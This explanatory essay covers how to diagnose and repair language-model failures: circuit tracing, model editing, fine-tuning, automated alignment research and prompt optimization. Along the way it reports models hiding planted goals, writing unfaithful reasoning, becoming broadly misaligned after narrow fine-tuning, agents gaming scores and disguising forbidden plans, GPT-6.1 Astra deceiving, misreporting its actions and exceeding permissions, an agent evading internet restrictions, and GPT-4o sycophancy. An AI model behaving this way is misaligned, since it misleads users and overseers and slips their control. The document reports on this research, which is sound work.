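Circuit tracing is a way to look for the cause of a failure by examining the computation that produced the answer. A neural network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated roles. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this problem that they developed at Anthropic.

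Researchers first train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using "features". Only a small share of the features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. The imitation is rough. On a varied set of prompts, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

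For the prompt under study, the researchers then add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original model. They also hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which control how it moves information from one part of the text to another. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, though it may compute it differently.

The next step is to draw an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the features that affect one another. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is:

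A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. A researcher then groups related features by hand and labels each group.

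The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

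Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and testing it can take longer. According to the interpretability website Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have worked together to replicate and extend the work.

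The method leaves out some things that matter for a case like the refund. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one piece of text instead of another. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph connected the model's answer, "B", to the label of the right option but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. A model that has to check a date in an email against a limit in a policy may well depend on attention in the same way.

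Researchers also could not trace why a model refused a garbled request, and the graph's contents for the garbled words were almost all error terms. The graphs normally leave out inactive features too, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it stayed inactive.

### Audits of a model with a planted goal

It is hard to judge a diagnostic method when nobody knows the true cause of a failure, but researchers can plant a cause themselves. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which researchers tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that others had trained for the game. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Its trainers then trained it further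 to hide these beliefs.

*Diff Mining* describes a technique that compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. When applied to the model from the game, it picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the false beliefs. It also picked out "AI", the theme all 52 shared. Such words give an auditor something to investigate, but the technique requires the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and the shop probably has neither.

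Researchers can also find a planted goal without knowing how it produced a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model with the same kind of goal for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it answered "Chocolate". The graph contained a weak path from features for reward-model biases to this answer. Stronger paths came from features for cooking in general, as if training had also taught the model to mention chocolate whenever food came up. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

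So the weak path contributed to the answer, but it wasn't the only cause. An auditor who stopped at the hidden goal would have missed the model's general habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the features changed this one answer, but the experiment didn't show that doing so would repair the model.

### Asking the model

The shop could ask the model why it refused. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is often the only clue for someone without access to the weights. Its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

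A model's written steps sometimes don't show how it reached its answer. In one example that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a target answer, making up the value of an intermediate calculation so that its written steps would lead to the target. A person reading those steps would have seen a calculation that ran forward to its result. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

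It is therefore better to treat written reasoning as a hypothesis and test it. If the model miscounts and writes that the customer bought the item 31 days ago, the engineer can correct the number in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model then approves the refund, the miscount probably mattered. If it still refuses, the cause is probably something else.

This test relies on a model's written reasoning, and one of the newest models provides less of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6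 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company had not intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Monitorability differs from faithfulness. A model could describe its reasons accurately but write very little, which would leave an engineer investigating a refusal with fewer written steps to check.

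### What people who maintain models lack

Influence functions and circuit tracing are mostly tools for researchers with access to a model's weights. Zohra and Johnson asked people who maintain neural networks what they use in practice. Participants tracked training with commercial dashboards, but some relied more on print statements, logs and small tests. One wrote scripts to record the details of every failure in a table. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools can show that something is wrong but often do little to explain why.

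The findings are preliminary. Zohra and Johnson's online recruitment survey drew 228 responses, many of them invalid, and they had completed only four interviews, all with academic researchers. These researchers could inspect and retrain the networks they worked on, so they had more information for diagnosing a failure than a company that rents a model.

The participants wanted tools that would suggest a specific remedy, such as a lower learning rate when the error on test data keeps rising. They doubted that one automated tool could handle testing, debugging and repair together, because data and tasks keep changing and a tool with more functions has to rely on more assumptions. They also wanted better training for themselves. One complained that every tutorial explains how to build a model but not what might go wrong. Tutorials also tend to use small, clean datasets, while the real-world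 data this researcher had collected were "really ugly".

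## Repairing a model by changing its weights

Suppose the shop moves to a model with downloadable weights, and its engineer wants to correct the refusal on the thirtieth day. A good repair fixes that email, works when another customer makes the same request in different words, and leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. Later repairs also shouldn't undo it. Researchers have mostly tested repairs on single facts, which are simpler than a refund policy.

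### How ROME edits a fact

Model editing means calculating a change to selected weights, usually to replace one fact, instead of retraining the whole model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They restored the recorded activations one at a time to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring a single activation in a middle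 layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

A feed-forward part contains a matrix W, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values. Each key k is a list that represents a subject, and its value Wk is a list that encodes what the model has learned about that subject.

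To edit a fact, the engineer runs the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and averages the activations to get k. A search then finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, while changing its completion of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The last step is to change W so that k leads to v. In its simplest form, the new matrix is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

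Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the engineer wants the layer to produce and the value it currently produces, and kᵀk is the squared length of k. The method is called "rank-one" because the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. ROME's full formula also uses statistics about keys in Wikipedia text to change other stored pairs as little as possible.

In a small example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The engineer wants k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and kᵀk is 1, so the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

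| Input | Overlap with k | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit moves each output by the gap times the input's overlap with k. It makes the intended change for (1, 0) and doesn't affect (0, 1), which has no overlap with k, but it also changes the output for (0.8, 0.6), which the engineer didn't mean to change. That last change helps if (0.8, 0.6) represents the same subject in another sentence, and does harm if it represents a different subject that the model represents similarly. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes the unwanted effects of edits mainly to correlations in a model's internal space, which can differ from what people consider related.

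Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, because a model could not have learned them in pretraining. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME succeeded for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of their rewordings. They also tested neighbors, other subjects for which the old answer is correct. The correct answer was more probable than the false one for 83.0% of neighbors before an edit and 78.9% after.

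One test changed Pierre Curie's field in GPT-2 XL from physics to medicine. Two rival editing methods also made the model place Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine, but ROME didn't.

ROME edits one fact at a time, in one direction. An engineer who edits "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" has to edit "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts and did not investigate logical or numerical knowledge. The refund rule has no obvious subject to use as a key, and applying it means comparing two numbers, so ROME's success with facts about landmarks is little evidence that the shop could repair the rule this way.

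### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is best edited where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly the noise-and-restore test pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit worked at that layer.

At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the test's result was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the test's result raised this only to 94.8%. On average, edits scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, even though many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME normally edits.

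Meng and colleagues had found that, averaged over many facts, the layers identified by the noise-and-restore test matched the layers where editing worked best. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact and found no such match. They also designed an editing task that closely resembled the test. The test's results helped predict editing success on that task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the test to choose a layer.

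The test can still be right about where a model recalls a fact, because an edit elsewhere can override what the model recalls. But an engineer who has correctly diagnosed a failure may still not know which weights to change.

### What else an edit should change

If an engineer edits a model to say that Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also update its answer about which country he lives in, but not its answer about his mother's name. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences with several thousand edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They checked, for example, whether the model combined the new fact with others, applied it when the subject was called by another name, and kept facts that should stay the same.

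Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions, depending on the model and the set of facts. Cohen and colleagues excluded from these averages edits that failed outright and questions the model couldn't answer beforehand. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them. In at least 68% of the failures the researchers sampled, the model gave a new wrong answer, wrote something irrelevant or declined to answer, rather than repeating its old answer. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still called logical consequences the most challenging category.

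Stating the new fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights, outperformed ROME by 29 percentage points on Meta's LLaMA.

### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Early tests also overstated how well edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 2 to correct its wrong answers to questions, one at a time. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

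Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers had scored the answers. Their software fed the model the correct tokens as it answered, so an early mistake could not lead to others. It also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let the edited models finish, one correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then kept repeating his name. On Llama 3, removing the cutoff lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%, even though the prompt included instructions that helped the model stop.

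A deployed model would need many repairs, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row. The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts. GRACE and WISE add new components and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
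|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but almost none of its edits worked. FT-M kept the most corrections but ruined nearly all the other answers. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but batching wouldn't help the shop much, because it finds its mistakes one at a time. No method reached 30% with any batch size.

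In another experiment, with only 100 edits in five batches, later batches undid many of the corrections from the first. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two stages of forgetting that can occur as edits accumulate. At first, the model gradually loses earlier edits and some of its general abilities. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work.

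Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and do not claim to have covered every method, so newer methods or larger models may do better. But anyone who reports a success rate near 100% should say whether the software let the model finish its own answers.

### Repair by further training

The shop could instead fine-tune the model on a few hundred emails with the right replies. Fine-tuning can teach a general habit, such as counting the thirtieth day, without anyone having to state it as a fact about a subject. But training lowers only the loss on those emails. The same weights also affect answers about postage, so the model may get worse at things it used to do well, which is called forgetting.

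Meng and colleagues measured how fine-tuning a model on one fact affects its other answers, as part of a comparison with ROME. After they fine-tuned GPT-J on a single false fact, it preferred the right answer for only 10.3% of prompts about related subjects, down from 83.0%. When they limited how far each weight could move, the figure was 78.6%, but the edit worked for only 47.9% of rewordings, compared with 96.6% without the limit. A stricter limit protects other answers but weakens the repair. Developers can also add examples of answers they want to keep, if they know which answers are at risk.

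Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley et al. called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts against what its developers and users want.

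*Nature* published a further paper on the effect, Betley, Warncke and colleagues' *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary of that paper, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. The researchers selected those questions, so the 20% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

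*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when researchers trained control models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on both the code's insecurity and its apparent purpose. An engineer who checked only the replies in a training set, and not the requests, could miss that purpose.

Even a careful check of the training data may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

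Betley and colleagues deliberately used consistently bad examples, unlike a shop that fine-tunes a model on polite, correct refund emails, so their results don't show that ordinary repairs often cause this kind of damage. But they do mean that testing a repaired model only on the task it was trained for isn't enough. How the behavior spreads from one task to another remains unclear, according to Nature Asia (2026), and Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when changing a model will cause this spread.

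### Automated researchers that repair models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the best evidence that further training can repair a model without much damage. Working with Anthropic, they had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Anthropic had already published *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a similar system for reducing sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

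For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring program then checked the code. Agents were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and separate software scored the result. The agents shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours.

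The score combined three to five benchmarks for the behavior. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, its result is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero, however well it does on the others. This matters because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

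The researchers checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

For all ten behaviors, the agents found methods that worked. In each case, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a program that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every behavior and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

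Human researchers did worse under the same scoring. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven behaviors, and then carried out their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviors, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

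They also checked whether the agents cheated, and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best came from a flagged attempt.

A further experiment used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. This time, the researchers scored all ten behaviors together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware of being tested. After about 60 hours, the best method reached an alignment score of 65% with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

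These results are strong evidence against the idea that changing a model's weights always does as much harm as good. However, two requirements for a good repair remain partly untested. One is that the repair leaves the model's other abilities intact. Suppose a knowledge test has 500 questions and the original model gets 70% right. The confidence interval for that score extends about four percentage points either way, so a repaired model could lose about eight points before its interval stopped overlapping with the original's. A method can therefore pass this check and still do noticeable damage. The average score can also stay the same while the model starts getting different questions wrong. Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve capability and may harm abilities they didn't measure. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which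 is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model may well undergo.

The method also requires a benchmark for the failure. The paper limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the title of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader. The shop could write a test for refunds near the deadline, but not for a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when tasks are hard to supervise, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. Developers might then be confident in a repair that had failed.

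### Deciding not to release a model

A developer that can't repair a new model well enough can decide not to release it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company said on September 28, 2026, that it had dropped plans to launch the model in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

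Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved in another respect, showing less "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorized actions. That is plausible, since a model that keeps going after an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. But the press accounts don't show that the same training caused both changes. Neither Rai nor Mint gives rates for the old and new models, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the new one was.

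OpenAI plans to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. At the time of that report, however, training of OpenAI's most advanced models was on hold because of a separate incident on September 20, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said that agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

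Holding back the new model protects customers from its faults but doesn't fix the faults in the model they already have. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

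## Repairing a model through its prompt

A developer who rents a model can't change its weights, but can change its prompt at any time. The shop could add "The thirtieth day counts as within the refund period" to its system prompt. A prompt patch is an instruction that a developer adds or removes to correct a particular failure. If this patch stops the refusals on the thirtieth day, the shop has repaired the model for its own purposes.

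### How text steers fixed weights

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text before it. If x is a customer's email and y is a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". When the shop puts an instruction s in front of the email, every factor also depends on s, and the product becomes P(y | s, x). The weights stay the same, but the activations change, because attention carries information from the instruction to the positions where the model computes its answer.

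Suppose the model refuses 40% of thirtieth-day emails without the new sentence and 1% with it. Nothing in the software checks that a reply follows the instruction, so the shop should still expect about 20 wrong refusals out of 2,000 such emails, whereas a date comparison in ordinary code would produce none.

Prompt patches are popular because they take effect within minutes, anyone can read them, and deleting the added sentence undoes the change. They also need no access to the weights, which matters because many developers build applications on models they cannot fine-tune (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA*).

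However, the new sentence precedes every email, so it may also change some replies to unrelated ones, such as those about postage. The customer's email is part of the same text and can counteract the new sentence, for example if it quotes another shop's 29-day policy. An instruction also may not supply a skill the model lacks. Telling a model to count days correctly won't necessarily stop it from miscounting, although telling it to write out both dates first might.

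### Writing a prompt by hand

A careful engineer starts by collecting the emails the model got wrong, each with the right answer, and a larger number that it got right. The engineer then runs the model on each email several times, so that one lucky approval isn't mistaken for a repair.

The engineer then guesses the cause. Perhaps "within 30 days" is ambiguous, or the model never works out how many days have passed. If the wording is ambiguous, the engineer could change it to "30 days or fewer, counting the thirtieth". If the model isn't counting the days, the engineer could add an instruction to state the delivery date, the date of the email and the difference between them before deciding. The engineer tries one edit at a time, reruns the whole collection, and keeps the edit only if the failures become rarer and the other emails still get the right reply. Finally, the engineer tests the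 prompt on emails that weren't used during editing.

This is slow, and it gets harder when an application calls a model more than once. The shop might use one call to extract the dates and another to write the reply. If the reply is wrong, the error could come from either prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of writing such prompts as "manual trial and error" and offers a program that searches for better prompts instead.

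### Programs that write prompts

A prompt optimizer needs an application, a set of example inputs and a way to score the results. Agrawal and colleagues describe the application by its prompts, π, and its weights, θ. Fine-tuning looks for a better θ. A prompt optimizer leaves θ alone and looks for:

π* = the π that gives the highest average of score(x; π, θ) over the inputs x

Nobody can try every possible string of words, so an optimizer has to propose a limited number of prompts and find the good ones with little computation.

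MIPRO, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' optimizer, first runs the application on the example inputs. When the final result scores well, MIPRO saves what happened at each stage as a worked example that could go into that stage's prompt. It then asks a language model to propose several instructions for each stage, based on some of these worked examples and a summary of the data and the application.

MIPRO then has to choose a combination of instructions and examples. With 10 candidate instructions and 10 sets of worked examples for each of two stages, there are 10,000 combinations. MIPRO tries one on a small random batch of inputs and uses the score to update a statistical model of which choices score well together. It uses that model to pick the next combination to try. Periodically, MIPRO scores the most promising combinations on the full set of inputs, and it finally returns the best of these.

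With Meta's Llama 3 as the underlying model, MIPRO beat other optimizers on five of seven applications, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Worked examples often produced the largest gains, but instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules, such as rules for refunds.

MIPRO's search has a built-in limit, which is that it chooses among proposals it made at the start, and the scores don't help it write better ones. GEPA, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues designed, writes new proposals throughout. In each round it:

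1. picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs the application on a small batch of inputs;
2. gives a language model the results, including the application's written reasoning and any error messages, and has it rewrite the prompt;
3. runs the rewritten prompt on the same batch and discards it if the average score hasn't improved;
4. otherwise adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate set of examples.

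When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the separate set. In one application that searches for documents, GEPA turned a single sentence that named the inputs and the output into about a page of advice. The advice included looking up the population of the whole Madeira archipelago when the first document covered only one parish.

GEPA sometimes builds on a prompt that has a lower average score than another but does better on certain examples. Suppose prompt A handles 80 of 100 emails correctly and prompt B handles 60, but only B gets five emails about gifts right. A search that always built on the prompt with the best average would drop B and lose whatever in its wording helped with those five. GEPA keeps B in the pool and sometimes builds on it, with a probability that depends on how many examples B handles at least as well as any other prompt.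 Agrawal and colleagues call this Pareto-based selection.

GEPA's overall gain was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, a version of MIPRO. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA also beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. It did so by 6% on average over six tasks and by up to 20%, with as few as 1/35 as many trial runs. Changing the prompt can therefore compete with changing the weights, at least on a small model and when the aim is a higher average score.

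### Answers that a better average hides

Step 3 of GEPA's loop accepts any rewrite that raises the average score on the batch, so a rewrite that fixes three emails and breaks two will pass. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted such fixes and breakages item by item in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*.

They used an optimizer of their own, in which GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller OpenAI models. They then compared the original prompt with the final one on test questions that the optimizer had not seen. If R is the number of answers that went from wrong to right and G the number that went from right to wrong, then:

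net change = R − G

churn = R + G

Accuracy depends only on the net change. The table gives the results on five benchmarks, which cover contest mathematics (AIME), removing private details from requests (PUPA), following precise format rules (IFBench), deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay in court, and six academic subjects from the MMLU test.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Newly right | Newly wrong |
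|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.3% | 50.0% | 3 | 4 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 65.8% | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.7% | 71.1% | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | 40.5% | 45.2% | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.9% | 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 71.4% | 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 75.1% | 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
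| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 81.0% | 83.3% | 17 | 8 |

In total, the new prompts fixed 101 answers and broke 59. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine rows, but in six of those seven the new prompt also broke answers that had been right. On the hearsay task, the optimizer replaced GPT-4.1 Mini's one-sentence instruction with a sensible-looking six-step procedure. The model went from 35 right answers to 36 on the 49 test questions, but 13 of its answers changed.

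Some of this could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Mitra and Mahmud reran one unchanged IFBench prompt on 42 questions, and only one answer changed. An edited prompt had changed ten answers. The two runs started from different prompts, and one rerun is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the edits caused most of the churn.

The gains were also smaller on new questions. In the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions, which the optimizer used to choose a prompt, and by 5.2 points on the test questions. In a separate experiment on hearsay, the optimizer raised test accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% without access to the test questions. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave it those questions, accuracy on them reached 95.3%. If an engineer at the shop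 writes a patch while looking at ten failed emails, success on those ten is very weak evidence that the patch will work on others.

Telling the optimizer which answers its last edit had fixed and which it had broken helped somewhat. In a small trial on hearsay, an average of 3.1 of the 25 working examples changed per round with this information, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

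The study used small test sets and didn't test MIPROv2 or GEPA. Its optimizer always continues from the latest rewrite, even a bad one. One rewrite, which GEPA would probably have discarded, lowered accuracy on the hearsay validation questions from 68% to 44%, and the next raised it to 72%. GEPA also did better on the AIME problems, where it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 49.3% to 59.3%, though the two studies used different starting prompts and procedures. The amount of breakage may well differ between optimizers. Anyone who has the graded answers from before and after an edit can count the breakage without running the model again.

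### GPT-4o: a patch on Sunday, a rollback on Monday

Providers patch prompts too, and they have described several cases in enough detail to show what the patch did. In one case, the fault was in the weights of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

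OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the users' reactions.

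Those reactions were a poor check on this update, because it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to rate agreement highly, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and will also do well in the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no figures. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

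The prompt change was a stopgap until the rollback was complete. The rollback was the better repair because it didn't require knowing the cause. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Finding the right sentence to add to the prompt to counteract this would have been guesswork, whereas the previous weights had a known record.

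The rollback, however, also removed whatever was good about the update, which was also meant to make better use of memory and more recent data, and it brought back the old version's faults. Only whoever controls the weights can roll back a model. The shop can restore last week's prompt whenever it likes, but it can restore last week's model only if the provider still offers it.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training methods and system prompts.

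### Goblins that outlived a prompt

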